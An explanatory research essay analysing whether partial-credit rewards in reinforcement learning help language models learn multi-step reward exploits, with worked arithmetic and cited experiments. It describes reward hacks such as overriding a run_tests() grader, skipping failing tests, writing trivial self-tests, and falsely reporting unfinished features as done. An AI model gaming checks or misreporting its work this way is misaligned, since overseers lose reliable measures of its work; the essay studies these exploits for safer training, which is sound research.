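# Partial-credit rewards and the learning of multi-step reward exploits

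## Binary rewards, graded rewards and multi-step exploits

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or a judge gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and an update to the model's parameters makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Developers of language models use this method for programming, mathematics and long tasks that involve software tools, and for each task they have to decide how finely the reward should measure success. For a programming problem with ten tests, they can reward only programs that pass all ten, or they can give a tenth of the reward for each test passed.

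Rewarding a model for each test it passes is a form of partial credit. It gives the model something to learn from on a hard problem, where it may never pass all ten tests in the attempts it gets and so never earn an all-or-nothing reward. But some rewards have loopholes that take several steps to exploit. If partial credit helps a model learn a hard task piece by piece, it may also help the model learn such a loophole piece by piece. Or it may make the model less likely to learn the loophole, because honest but unfinished work also earns some reward.

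### From a score to a change in behaviour

The model under training is the policy: a rule that gives each possible action a probability. One complete attempt sampled from the policy is a rollout, or episode. A language model writes its rollout token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), but the reward usually arrives only at the end. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, therefore treat the whole text as a single action and use one of the oldest update rules in the field, REINFORCE:

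change in parameters ∝ (R − b) × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here x is the task, y the rollout, R its reward and π(y | x) the probability that the policy gives to y. The term with ∇ is the direction to change the parameters to make y more likely. The baseline b is an estimate of what an ordinary attempt would score. The update makes the rollout more likely if R is above b and less likely if R is below b. The difference R − b is called the advantage, and its magnitude scales the update.

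Only sampled rollouts enter this formula. A solution or exploit that the policy never produces has no term of its own in the update, however much reward it would have earned. Its probability can still change through updates on other rollouts, because all behaviours share the same parameters.

### Binary, graded and shaped rewards

For a problem with K tests, the two basic choices are

binary reward = 1[all K tests passed]

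pass rate = (tests passed) / K

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A program that passes eight tests of ten gets 0 from the binary reward and 0.8 from the pass rate. One might suspect that the distinction hardly matters in practice, because a wrong program tends to fail everything. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, checked this while training a model of 7 billion parameters. Leaving aside the problems on which every attempt scored the same, 47.2% of attempts had a pass rate strictly between 0 and 1. So the middle of the scale is well populated, at least on their problems.

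A graded reward is any reward that can take values between failure and full success, and the pass rate is the simplest kind. The designer decides what counts as partial success, and small choices change the reward a lot. The linear reward in *RefineRL* (2026), a system for competitive programming, counts only the tests passed before the first failure. A program that fails the first of ten tests and passes the other nine gets 0.9 from the pass rate but 0 from the linear reward.

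A second kind is the weighted rubric, a checklist with points:

rubric reward = (w₁s₁ + … + wₘsₘ) / (w₁ + … + wₘ)

where sⱼ is the score on item j and wⱼ its weight. With tests as the items and equal weights, this is the pass rate again, as *Beyond Binary* (2026) points out. Rubrics are more useful where no program can check the work. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, had a language model grade test cases that another model had written. A test case got 1 point if its input was valid and its expected answer correct, 0.3 if only one of these held, and 0 if neither did, and the grader averaged the points. One perfect test case and one half-right one come to 0.65.

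Shaped rewards work differently. They add extra reward for intermediate progress on top of whatever the task itself pays:

total reward = task reward + c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T

where c_t is the bonus for step t. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) has an example from agents that write programs to train other models. A program that fails completely gets −10, and the scoring script adds 0.1 for each stage that it sees completed, such as loading the data or building the model. It recognises a stage by a line that the program prints on reaching it. The designers had a separate copy of the language model insert those print statements. Had they left this to the agent under training, it would have had a reason to print the lines without doing the work.

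### Why a group with equal scores yields no learning

Much current training of language models gets its baseline by sampling several rollouts of the same task and comparing them with one another. Two methods matter here. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in its work on mathematical reasoning. For a group of N rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_N, the advantage of rollout i is

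GRPO: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues took from earlier work and tried on language models, compares each rollout with the others and skips the division:

RLOO: Aᵢ = rᵢ − (mean of the other N − 1 rewards)

Leaving a rollout's own reward out of its baseline keeps the estimate unbiased, because the baseline then does not depend on that rollout. In both methods, a rollout's reward matters only in comparison with the rewards of the other rollouts for the same task. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this comparison as the reason GRPO often uses many more samples per task than older methods.

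A hypothetical example shows how this affects partial credit. In a group of four attempts at a problem with ten tests, the best attempt passes eight.

| Tests passed | Binary reward | Advantage from binary reward | Pass rate | GRPO advantage from pass rate | RLOO advantage from pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.33 | −0.13 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.33 | −0.13 |
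| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | +1.67 | +0.67 |

Under the binary reward, every rollout's reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero. (GRPO would then divide zero by zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator.) The four attempts use computing time without changing the model. The training code of *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) therefore keeps only samples with nonzero advantage and updates the model only once it has a full batch of them.

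The same happens under the pass rate if all four attempts pass two tests each or all four pass everything. Partial credit helps only by making scores differ within a group. In the table it does, and the update then pushes the policy towards whatever the eight-test program did, whether that was a nearly correct algorithm or a trick. Li and colleagues describe a brute-force program that passed 84% of the tests before running out of time and could get a larger advantage than a program whose approach was closer to correct.

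If a designer cuts partial credit to a tenth, so that the four attempts earn 0, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.08, the RLOO advantages shrink tenfold. The GRPO advantages barely change, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the differences. Under GRPO, small partial rewards therefore change the policy about as much as large ones in a group where no attempt fully succeeds. Li and colleagues suggest that this may be why the pass rate sped up early learning more under GRPO than under RLOO.

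### Exploits, and exploits that take more than one step

A reward exploit, or reward hack, is behaviour that earns high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind define it similarly. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for exploits aimed at the reward or the measuring mechanism, and uses "specification gaming" for the wider behaviour of satisfying a goal as stated but not as intended.

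Some exploits need only a single action, such as writing a program that recognises the inputs in the test suite and returns the expected outputs from a list. Others need preparation. Farquhar and colleagues define multi-step reward hacking as an undesired strategy over several steps that achieves a high return (the sum of the rewards over the episode) through two or more of those steps together. Each of these must be necessary for the high return, and none may be sufficient on its own. They define a step as a stretch of behaviour that ends when the policy receives a reward, or a response from the environment that it could react to. A long program written in one go is therefore one step, even if it contains several tricks, while an agent that edits a file, runs it, reads the error message and edits again has taken several steps.

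In one of their set-ups, a model first writes test cases for a programming problem and then writes a program. The second reward is the fraction of the model's own tests that the program passes. The model can exploit this by writing ten copies of one trivial test, such as a list that is already sorted, and then submitting a sorting program that returns its input unchanged. That program would fail varied tests, and the model gains little from the trivial tests if the program it writes next does not run.

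Partial credit does not make this exploit single-step, because the definition depends on whether one step is enough to earn the whole return. The set-up already includes partial credit, since the model receives a reward for the tests themselves, based on the rubric described above, with a tenth of the weight of the reward for the program. Ten copies of a trivial test are valid and correct, so they earn this reward, as honest tests would. But earning the whole return still takes both steps.

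### Collecting points and stepping stones

Partial credit can go wrong in two ways, which discussions of reward hacking often conflate. In the simpler one, the policy learns to collect easy partial rewards and stops improving. For example, *Agnostics* (2025), a project on training models to program in less common languages, trained a small model on competition problems in Lua, with a reward of 1 for a correct program and 0.2 for one that finished without an error but printed a wrong answer. The model began announcing a "draft" and submitting programs that ignored the problem, for instance by printing "0". On 105 held-out problems, two such runs solved 13.3% and 15.6%, against 24.8% for a model trained without the partial reward. The drop on a second benchmark was smaller, from 23.0% to 18.6% and 20.2%. Two other runs with the same settings and no partial credit scored 19.9% and 21.6% there,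 so some of this gap may be noise.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the same pattern in a reward that added points for good working habits to points for a right answer. By training step 1302, the reward was still rising while accuracy fell. These exploits are real and damaging, but none is multi-step. Printing "0" brings a model no closer than printing nothing to either a correct program or a cheat that would earn the full reward.

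The other way, which is the one that matters for multi-step exploits, is through stepping stones. A stepping stone is a rewarded intermediate behaviour that makes the next step of a longer behaviour more likely to be sampled. Designers want stepping stones for honest work. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives intermediate scores for valid syntax, for running without a crash and for producing output, in the hope that a weak model will progress from one to the next. In its pilot, which used 20 prompts per model, only the partial-credit version passed any test, and it did so on just one prompt, so the pilot is far too small to prove anything. The same idea applies to exploits. Farquhar and colleagues make this point in an appendix on the limits of their own method, which trains a model to look only a few steps ahead. If setting up a hack happens to earn high reward by itself, the model can learn the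 set-up "by accident", and the rest of the hack is then short enough to find. They think this is much less dangerous than a model that optimises for the whole hack from the start.

If partial credit helps the policy learn to earn the full return, the behaviour that earns the full return becomes more common because the earlier step did. If the policy is only collecting partial credit, that behaviour stays rare. Reward rises in both cases, so the reward curve alone can't distinguish them. The same reward scheme can produce either result. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compares a reward of 0.5 for each of two constraints with a binary reward for meeting both, in cases where one constraint is much easier for the policy at the start. Sometimes the policy trained with partial credit learned only the easy constraint, while the one trained with the binary reward learned both. In other cases,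 partial credit led the policy to learn both quickly, and the binary reward failed. These constraints were legitimate requirements, and there is less evidence about exploits. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) still lists hacks that involve a sequence of intermediate actions as future work.

### What the disagreement is about

One view is that partial credit makes multi-step exploits learnable, because training can reinforce each rewarded step without waiting for a rollout that contains them all. The opposing view is that partial credit makes exploits less attractive, because honest attempts that fall short now earn some reward, which reduces the advantage of cheating. Both can be true of the same reward, since the first is about whether the policy finds the exploit and the second is about how much more the exploit earns than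 an honest attempt.

They disagree on four questions. The first is whether partial credit can lead a policy to behaviour it never samples, or only speeds up the learning of behaviour it already samples occasionally. The second is whether the steps of an exploit earn points at all, since a test suite may give credit for honest progress and none for the tampering that an exploit has to begin with. The third is whether language models need rewarded steps to find an exploit, since they start training with a great deal of knowledge about how software and graders work and may simply try the whole exploit at once. The fourth is whether a designer can keep the help that partial credit gives on hard tasks while removing the path to the exploit.

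## The case that partial credit makes multi-step exploits learnable

A judge might grade a coding agent on a four-item checklist: the project contains tests, all the tests pass, the tests cover most of the code, and a summary lists every requested feature as finished. The agent can tick all four items without doing the job by adding test files that check nothing, setting the test runner to skip failing tests, excluding untested files from the coverage count, and listing unfinished features as finished. This is a multi-step exploit because each trick ticks one item and only the four together earn full marks.

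Suppose that before training, the policy uses each trick in one attempt out of twenty, independently of the others. How long training takes to find the whole exploit then depends almost entirely on which intermediate steps the reward gives credit for.

### Finding four steps at once, or one at a time

Let k be the number of steps and p the probability that an attempt contains any given one. A binary reward pays only for attempts that contain all k, which happens with probability p^k, so the policy needs on average

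1 / p^k = p^−k

attempts for its first success. With k = 4 and p = 0.05, that is 160,000 attempts.

Now let the reward pay a quarter of the total for each step. The policy waits 1/p = 20 attempts on average for the first step, and training then makes that step nearly certain. The next step takes another 20 attempts, and so on, for a total of

k / p

or 80 attempts. The binary reward multiplies the difficulties of the steps and partial credit adds them. A fifth step would raise the first figure to 3.2 million and the second to 100.

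The figure of 80 optimistically assumes that a policy learns a step from a single success. If each step takes ten successes, the policy needs at most 800 attempts (fewer in practice, because the step becomes more common with every success). But learning from the binary reward also requires repeated successes, so the comparison still holds. In one respect, 80 is too high, because the four tricks on the checklist can come in any order and the policy can learn them in parallel. On average, every trick appears at least once within about 41 attempts.

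Researchers who study exploration, or how a reinforcement learning agent finds rewards, have long known about this multiplication. Their standard example is the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. To earn the first reward, a key, the player has to get down a ladder, a rope and another ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, write the chance of getting the key as the product of the chances of completing these five tasks. Random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm that did well on many other Atari games, scored 0 after 200 million frames.

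Salimans and Chen also studied a toy version of the problem, the "blind cliff walk". An agent has to pass through N states in a row, and in each state one of two actions moves it forward while the other drops it off the cliff. The only reward is at the far end, so random search needs on the order of 2^N steps. Salimans and Chen keep the reward unchanged but start the agent one step from the end of a recorded demonstration, let it learn that step, move the starting point back a little, and repeat. The run time then grows with the square of N instead of exponentially. (They count single actions, while k/p counts whole attempts and so grows only in proportion to k.) On the real game, the same method scored 74,500, above every earlier published result they list.

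Here the agent learns the steps from last to first and the reward never changes, so this isn't partial credit. It does show that the number of attempts needed grows exponentially because the agent has to get all the steps right before learning any of them. Partial credit removes the same obstacle by letting the agent learn the steps in order, starting with the first.

### What a group of sixteen attempts contains

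When a training method compares attempts within a group, the policy learns from a task only if the scores in the group differ. With groups of 16, the size that Li and colleagues used, about one group in 10,000 contains the full four-step exploit. If no honest attempt succeeds either, the binary reward gives every attempt in the other groups zero, and the policy doesn't change. But 56% of groups contain a given step of the exploit and 96% contain at least one of the four, so credit for each step makes the scores differ in most groups.

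An exploit with odds of one in 10,000 is rare, but it can still turn up in a large training run. Li and colleagues trained for 768 updates on 64 problems at a time, for a total of 786,432 attempts. If every problem had allowed this four-step exploit at these odds, it would have appeared about five times in a run of that size. A policy trained with a binary reward could therefore still find the exploit, but only in a handful of isolated successes, each of which would push the policy once. With a fifth step, there would probably be no successes.

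One could object that the binary reward still favours the exploit on average, however rare the successes are. This is true, and a small model shows by how much. Give the policy one adjustable number per step, a logit θᵢ, which sets the probability of step i:

pᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−θᵢ))

A small increase in θᵢ raises pᵢ by pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) times as much. The expected reward is the product of the pᵢ under the binary reward and their average under additive credit. When all the steps have the same probability p, the slope of the expected reward with respect to each logit is

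binary reward: (1 − p) p^k

additive credit: p(1 − p) / k

In the example, these are about 0.000006 and 0.012, so the second is 1/(k·p^(k−1)) = 2,000 times the first. The ratio of 160,000 attempts to 80 is also 2,000, because the algebra is the same.

So a binary reward has an expected gradient towards the exploit, but almost no sampled group provides it, because thousands of groups contain no success for every one that does. More samples per update would reduce the noise but would not increase the expected gradient, which is smallest where the policy starts. Even if the policy could follow the exact expected gradient, raising each step's probability from 0.05 to 0.5 would take about 46,000 units of training (the learning rate times the number of updates) under the binary reward, compared with about 100 under additive credit.

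### Why one score at the end is enough

A language model can learn separate steps from partial credit even though it usually gets one number for a whole attempt. In the checklist example, an attempt that contains a given trick scores 0.25 more on average than one without it. Chance variation in the other three tricks changes the score with a standard deviation of about 0.09. The effect of one trick is therefore easy to detect by comparing attempts, even though the policy isn't told which trick earned the points. Under the binary reward, a given trick raises the average score by only 1/8,000.

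Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, prove a more general version. They analyse a simple procedure that looks a few steps ahead. At each point in a task, it tries every short sequence of actions, finishes each one many times with random play, averages the scores, keeps the first action of the best sequence and moves on. The effective horizon H combines how far ahead the procedure has to look with how many random completions it needs. For a task of T steps with A possible actions at each, the total cost is

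T² × A^H

If exactly one sequence of T actions earns a reward, H is about as large as T, and the training required grows exponentially with the length of the task. If every correct action earns 1, H hardly grows with T. H stays just as small if the total is given only at the end of the episode. This last case is close to a pass rate, which also adds up separate successes and gives the total once.

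They compared the theory with practice in 155 games and grid worlds. Among the environments that PPO (a widely used learning algorithm) solved, their bound had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number of steps PPO needed, against 0.24 for the worst-case bound. They also built 77 versions of their 33 grid worlds with shaped rewards, to test whether the theory could predict how much the shaping would help. The correlation between predicted and actual change was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, which gives the theory some support but shows that its predictions are imprecise. Every environment was deterministic, with at most 18 actions per step, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. Language models also generalise a great deal, applying what worked in one situation to similar ones, and the measure leaves this out.

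### The longest unpaid run

So far the reward has either paid for every step or only for the last. Real rewards mostly fall in between. An unpaid run is a stretch of consecutive necessary steps that earns nothing until its last step is done. A run of L steps takes about p^−L attempts, and the whole exploit takes the sum over its runs:

attempts ≈ p^−L₁ + p^−L₂ + …

Because each term is exponential in its length, the longest run accounts for most of the total. For the four-step exploit with p = 0.05:

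| The reward pays after | Longest unpaid run | Expected attempts |
|---|---|---|
| every step | 1 | 80 |
| steps 1, 2 and 4 | 2 | 440 |
| steps 2 and 4 | 2 | 800 |
| steps 1 and 4 | 3 | 8,020 |
| step 4 only | 4 | 160,000 |

An exploit that earns partial credit after steps 1 and 4 takes ten times as many attempts as one that earns it after steps 2 and 4, though both are rewarded twice along the way. The number of rewards is therefore a poor guide to how learnable an exploit is. Their spacing matters much more, and a designer who wanted to judge the risk would have to look for the longest run of steps without a reward.

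The idea has a precedent in the reward horizon, which Laud and DeJong introduced in 2003. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. Laud and DeJong explained shaped rewards as a way to shorten this horizon, and proved that when it is short, learning time depends on the size of a critical region of the task rather than the whole task. In their experiments, learning became faster as they went from no shaping to shaping every action, according to *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024), which also warns that badly chosen shaping may not speed up learning. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (2022) uses a different approach to prove a compatible result, that good shaping lets a learner ignore large parts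 of a task that it would otherwise have to explore. How much it can ignore depends on the quality of the shaping.

*Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) reports the most direct experiment on unrewarded steps. In its grid world, four agents have to get past lasers to reach an exit. An agent can block a laser of its own colour so that the others can pass, but a laser of any other colour kills it. The agents receive a reward of 1 for collecting a gem or reaching the exit and a penalty of 1 for dying. They receive no reward for getting past a laser, although no agent can finish without doing so.

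Molinghen and Lenaerts trained five algorithms on this task for 4 million steps. Two of them, which other researchers had designed to discover useful subgoals by themselves, did no better than the simplest of the other three. Molinghen and Lenaerts then added a reward for the first time each agent crossed each laser, in a form that leaves the best policy unchanged. All five algorithms now learned to bring the agents to the exit. The task, agents and algorithms were the same as before, so the missing rewards had caused the earlier failure.

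They also tested the assumption that frequent rewards make a task easy. On a small map, they removed up to four moves that earned nothing, so a larger share of the remaining moves earned a reward. Random exploration then reached the exit less often. This matches what the table shows, although their map made the route harder by closing off paths rather than by moving rewards.

When Molinghen and Lenaerts delayed the reward for a laser crossing by one to four steps, the agents learned worse policies, and longer delays made the policies worse. This seems to conflict with Laidlaw and colleagues, who found that moving all the rewards to the end leaves the effective horizon unchanged, but the two studies measured different things. An unchanged horizon means that the information is still in the scores, while the agents in the grid world had to learn, state by state, how much future reward to expect,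 which a delay makes harder. For a language model whose whole attempt gets a single advantage, a delay within the attempt makes no difference, so the result of Laidlaw and colleagues probably applies better.

### Steps that have to come in order

The tricks on the checklist were independent, and each could earn its points alone. In many exploits, though, each step depends on the one before. For example, an agent can't edit a settings file before it has found it. Does partial credit still help in these cases?

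Let the reward pay 1/k for each step completed in sequence. The expected reward is then (p + p² + … + p^k)/k at the start, since reaching step 2 means taking steps 1 and 2, and so on. The slope for the logit of step j is

(1 − p)(p^j + p^(j+1) + … + p^k) / k

With four steps and p = 0.05, the slopes for steps 1 to 4 are about 0.0125, 0.0006, 0.00003 and 0.0000015. Each is about twenty times smaller than the one before, so at first the policy learns step 1 and practically nothing else. Once step 1 is nearly certain, almost every attempt reaches the point where step 2 is possible, and the slope for step 2 rises to 0.0125. The same then happens with step 3 and later with step 4, though the slope for step 4 ends up slightly below 0.0125.

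Training therefore teaches the steps in order, always putting most of its weight on the next step the policy has not yet learned. The policy never has to find more than one new step at a time by chance. Learning in this order also means that the last step of an exploit can look unreachable for most of a training run. A developer who samples the policy early and finds no full exploit in thousands of attempts has learned little about whether one will appear later, because the probability of a full exploit changes with each step the policy learns.

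### How GRPO enlarges a small partial score

Making partial credit very small to prevent this, say 0.01 for a completed step and 1 for full success, slows the learning of the steps under RLOO but hardly at all under GRPO. The difference is largest when only one attempt in a group earns any reward.

Take a group of 16 attempts in which one attempt earns r and the other fifteen earn 0. The group mean is r/16 and the standard deviation is r√15/16, so the GRPO advantage of the attempt that scored is

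(r − r/16) / (r√15/16) = √15 ≈ 3.87

The size of the reward cancels out, so the only rewarded attempt gets an advantage of about 3.87 whether it earned 0.01 for an exploit's first step or 1 for a complete solution.

Under RLOO, the same attempt gets an advantage of r, so a score of 0.01 pushes the policy one-hundredth as much as a score of 1.

The cancellation holds only while no other attempt in the group scores. If a second attempt earns 1, the mean rises to 0.063, and the attempt that earned 0.01 falls below it and gets an advantage of about −0.22. So on tasks that the policy often solves, training does not reinforce an attempt that earns only a small partial score. But designers introduce partial credit for tasks that the policy almost never solves. On those tasks, most groups contain no full success, and an attempt that earns 0.01 gets the full advantage of 3.87 whenever no other attempt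 scores.

### Who makes the argument

The arithmetic in the exploration research above applies whether or not the designer wants the behaviour, although none of that research is about exploits. Salimans and Chen wanted an agent that could finish a game, and Laidlaw and colleagues wanted to know why some environments are hard. Developers already use partial credit to teach legitimate skills. In DELTA, a 2025 experiment, Sun and colleagues trained on the pass rate first and switched to a binary reward later. If partial credit helps a model learn an algorithm that it could not find in one go, it should also help a model learn an exploit, provided that the exploit's intermediate steps earn credit too.

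Few people have argued in writing that partial credit makes multi-step exploits learnable. Farquhar and colleagues come closest, remarking that a model could learn the set-up of a hack "by accident". Developers of programming models more often make a related but simpler complaint, that partial credit encourages hacking in general.

DeepCoder is an open programming model with 14 billion parameters, released in April 2025 by the research group Agentica and the company Together AI. In *DeepCoder*, Luo, Tan and colleagues (2025) explain why they chose not to give K/N of the reward to a program that passes K of N tests. They thought this might lead the model to print the answers to public tests directly, or to settle on programs that pass only simple edge cases. Their reward is 1 if a program passes every test they sample and 0 otherwise. Some problems have hundreds of tests, so they run the 15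 hardest for each problem, which they take to be the ones with the longest inputs.

The worry about edge cases is about a policy that collects easy points and stops there. Printing answers is closer to the argument here, because a model can build up a list of memorised answers piece by piece. With K/N credit, each answer it recognises raises its score. With the DeepCoder reward, a program that has memorised 14 answers out of 15 earns nothing. (Farquhar and colleagues would count such a program as a single step, but the arithmetic for its parts is the same.)

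Luo and colleagues also dropped every problem with fewer than five tests, because they had found that such problems encourage the model to recognise common test cases and print memorised answers. A binary reward offers little protection against this when a problem has few tests, because the model needs only a few correct answers to get the reward. If a model had an independent one-in-twenty chance of knowing each answer, it would pass a two-test problem in about 400 attempts and a five-test problem in about 3.2 million.

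The DeepCoder team presents its all-or-nothing reward as a precaution and reports no run with K/N credit for comparison, which limits how much weight its choice should carry. The team also gave up little by refusing partial credit. The average reward rose from 0.6 to 0.7 over training, so the model was already earning the full reward in most of its attempts. *DeepCoder 14B Preview*, Agentica's documentation for the model, adds that the team filtered some of the problems by difficulty in advance to keep them in a suitable range. A team whose model solves one problem in a thousand would lose much more by refusing partial credit.

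Li and colleagues examined which failed programs a pass-rate reward reinforces. They took 392 problems on which none of a group of 16 attempts had passed every test, and had a language model compare each failed program with a correct one. Some programs were close to correct and needed only small repairs. Others used the wrong algorithm, were too slow, or relied on heuristics that fitted the tests. On 225 of the 392 problems (57%), the pass rate gave a positive advantage to at least one program from the second group and a negative advantage to at least one that was nearly right. So partial credit often reinforces work that leads away from a correct solution. But the second group includes both programs that overfit the tests and honest but wrong attempts, so the figure doesn't measure how much of this was exploitation.

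### What the argument takes for granted

The factor of 2,000 depends on the steps being independent. In the example, the policy used each trick in one attempt out of twenty, whatever else it did. Suppose instead that it still uses the first trick that often, but then follows with each of the others nine times out of ten. The full exploit now appears about once in 27 attempts, and 45% of groups of 16 contain it. Training with a binary reward then finds the exploit almost as fast as training with partial credit, so partial credit has almost no advantage. This may well be the normal case for a model that already knows a particular exploit from its training text, because it would have learned the steps together. Correlation can also slow learning. If an agent that has added empty test files becomes less likely to touch the test runner, learning the full exploit through partial credit takes longer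 than k/p suggests.

The reward also has to cover every step, or at least leave no long gaps. The checklist did this because each trick happened to satisfy one of its items. With an ordinary test suite, an agent earns nothing for finding the file where the grader keeps its results. If a four-step exploit earns nothing until the third step is complete, it takes about 8,000 attempts, and generous credit for the fourth step hardly changes that. Partial credit for the honest parts of a task doesn't shorten the exploit's run of unrewarded steps unless some of the points fall within that run.

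Finally, the policy has to keep exploring after it has learned an early step. Once it takes the first step almost every time, all 16 attempts in a group earn the same 0.25, and the policy stops changing until one of them also takes a second step. If the second step still has a probability of 0.05, this happens in 56% of groups. But training on the first step may have made the policy's behavior less varied. If the probability of the second step has dropped to 0.005, only 8% of groups contain it, and if it has dropped to almost zero, the policy remains at a quarter of the reward.

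*The RL Perceptron* (2023) studies a simple learner that makes 13 decisions per episode and updates only when at least n of them are right. With a lower n, it learns faster at first but ends up less accurate, because the rule also reinforces some of the wrong decisions. In 104 of the 155 environments that Laidlaw and colleagues studied, an agent could find the best policy by always choosing the action that scored best when random play followed it, and PPO solved 80 of these. In the other 51, the action that scored best by this measure was sometimes wrong, and PPO solved only 15. An exploit resembles those 51 environments if its early steps earn high reward but lead away from the later ones, and a policy can then learn to complete the first step in every attempt without ever completing the second.

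## The case that partial credit makes exploits less attractive

Partial credit may make an exploit less attractive once the policy has found it. Training compares attempts at the same task, so how strongly it reinforces an exploit depends on what honest attempts earn. On a task that the policy can't yet solve, a binary reward gives every honest attempt 0 and a cheat that gets past the grader 1, so training reinforces only the cheat. If honest attempts earned something for the tests they pass, the cheat would have a smaller advantage.

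Developers usually adopt partial credit to help the model learn, not to discourage cheating. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes a training run on 1,700 tasks in which an attempt that satisfied 3 of 12 requested checks, without breaking anything that worked before, earned a reward of 0.25. The purpose was to let the model learn from groups in which every attempt fails.

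### One exploit among sixteen attempts

If one attempt in a group of 16 is an exploit that scores 1 and the other 15 are honest, the exploit's advantage depends on the honest scores as follows.

| Honest scores | Exploit's GRPO advantage | Exploit's RLOO advantage | Exploit's share of all positive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| fifteen at 0 | 3.87 | 1.00 | 100% |
| eight at 0.25, seven at 0.75 | 1.78 | 0.52 | 23% |
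| fifteen at 0.5 | 3.87 | 0.50 | 100% |
| twelve at 0, three at 1 | 1.73 | 0.80 | 25% |

If every honest attempt scores 0, the exploit gets the largest GRPO advantage possible in a group of this size. With partial credit and a mixture of weak and fairly good programs, the exploit's advantage falls by more than half. The seven programs that score 0.75 also get positive advantages, of 0.86 each. Together they receive more than three times as much reinforcement as the exploit, so most of the update favours honest work.

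But if all fifteen honest attempts score 0.5, the GRPO advantage of the exploit is back at 3.87, although the honest average has hardly changed. In general, for a group of 16,

exploit's GRPO advantage = √15 / √(1 + 16(s/d)²)

where d is the gap between the exploit's score and the honest average, and s is the standard deviation of the honest scores. When s is 0, the size of the gap cancels out. When s is above 0, the advantage falls as the honest scores spread out or as their average gets closer to the exploit. Under RLOO, the advantage is simply d, so a higher honest average always reduces it.

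Under GRPO, the argument therefore also requires honest attempts to receive different rewards. They often will, because programs fail in different ways. But if one test is too hard for the policy and the other nine are easy, every honest program may pass the same nine. Each then scores 0.9, and GRPO reinforces the exploit as strongly as if they had all scored 0.

A binary reward can also limit an exploit's advantage if the policy sometimes solves the task honestly. With three honest solutions in the group, the exploit's GRPO advantage is 1.73, slightly less than with the mixture of partial scores. Under RLOO, the partial scores lower the exploit's advantage more than the three honest solutions do. The case for partial credit is therefore strongest on tasks that the policy never solves honestly.

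### A delay, and what the policy learns in the meantime

As long as some honest attempts score below 1, an exploit that scores 1 beats the group average. Partial credit makes its advantage smaller but never negative. A small model shows what this means over a whole training run. Suppose the policy uses the exploit with probability p, set by a single logit, and otherwise makes an honest attempt that earns h on average. The expected reward is p + (1 − p)h, and its slope with respect to the logit is

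p(1 − p)(1 − h)

Raising h from 0 to 0.5 halves this slope at every value of p. The exploit then needs twice as much training to reach any given frequency, but it still reaches that frequency if h stays at 0.5. The slope is zero only when honest attempts earn as much as the exploit.

Partial credit therefore has to both reduce the gap and help the policy learn to solve the task before the exploit takes over. It helps with the second because the policy can improve its honest attempts while the exploit is still rare, so h rises during training.

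This argument depends on partial points rewarding real progress. The small model in *Agnostics* learned to collect a partial reward of 0.2 with programs that ignored the problem. Such a policy earns more for its non-exploiting attempts but is no closer to a solution.

### A direct comparison of graded and binary rewards

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested how graded rewards affect exploitation. They write that people typically expect these rewards, which they call dense, to reduce reward hacking by leaving less room for it, but they don't name anyone who has argued this.

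Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, was trained to solve medium and hard programming problems in Python. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the answer. If the model's code defines a function with the same name, it replaces the real one, so the model's own code evaluates its answer. Some of the resulting programs checked only the examples in the problem statement, while others printed test values without checking them or skipped the tests.

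The binary reward gave a program 3 points for passing every test, while the graded reward gave it 3 points multiplied by the fraction of tests it passed. Wong and colleagues used GRPO with 16 attempts at each of 16 problems per training step, for 400 steps, and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. The model wrote its answers without reasoning first.

Exploits became widespread slightly later under the graded reward, but the difference was not statistically significant. The policy discovered its first exploit no later than under the binary reward, but exploits then took slightly longer to spread through its answers. By the end of training, the exploitation rates under the two rewards barely differed, and the model trained with the graded reward could solve only slightly more problems without exploits.

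The timing fits the argument, since partial credit should affect how strongly training reinforces an exploit, not whether the policy happens to find it. The first 50 exploits also received a lower average advantage under the graded reward. Wong and colleagues think this was probably because the other attempts had a higher average reward. Under GRPO, a higher average could have had this effect only if the scores of the honest attempts also varied, as pass rates usually do.

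The effect was still far too small to protect the model. With ten seeds, the experiment could easily have missed a modest delay, but a delay is of little use if the exploit takes over anyway. The small model predicts this outcome when honest attempts improve too slowly.

The graded reward also caused a problem in two runs, one with the loophole and one without it. The model's answers suddenly grew until nearly all of them hit the length limit. Wong and colleagues attribute this mainly to how partial credit ranked failures. On some problems, a partly correct program received a more negative advantage than a long, useless answer, so training made the useless answers more common relative to the partly correct ones. The researchers did not see this growth in length under the binary reward. Two runs are too few to say how often it happens, but they suggest that partial credit changes how training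 treats failures as well as exploits.

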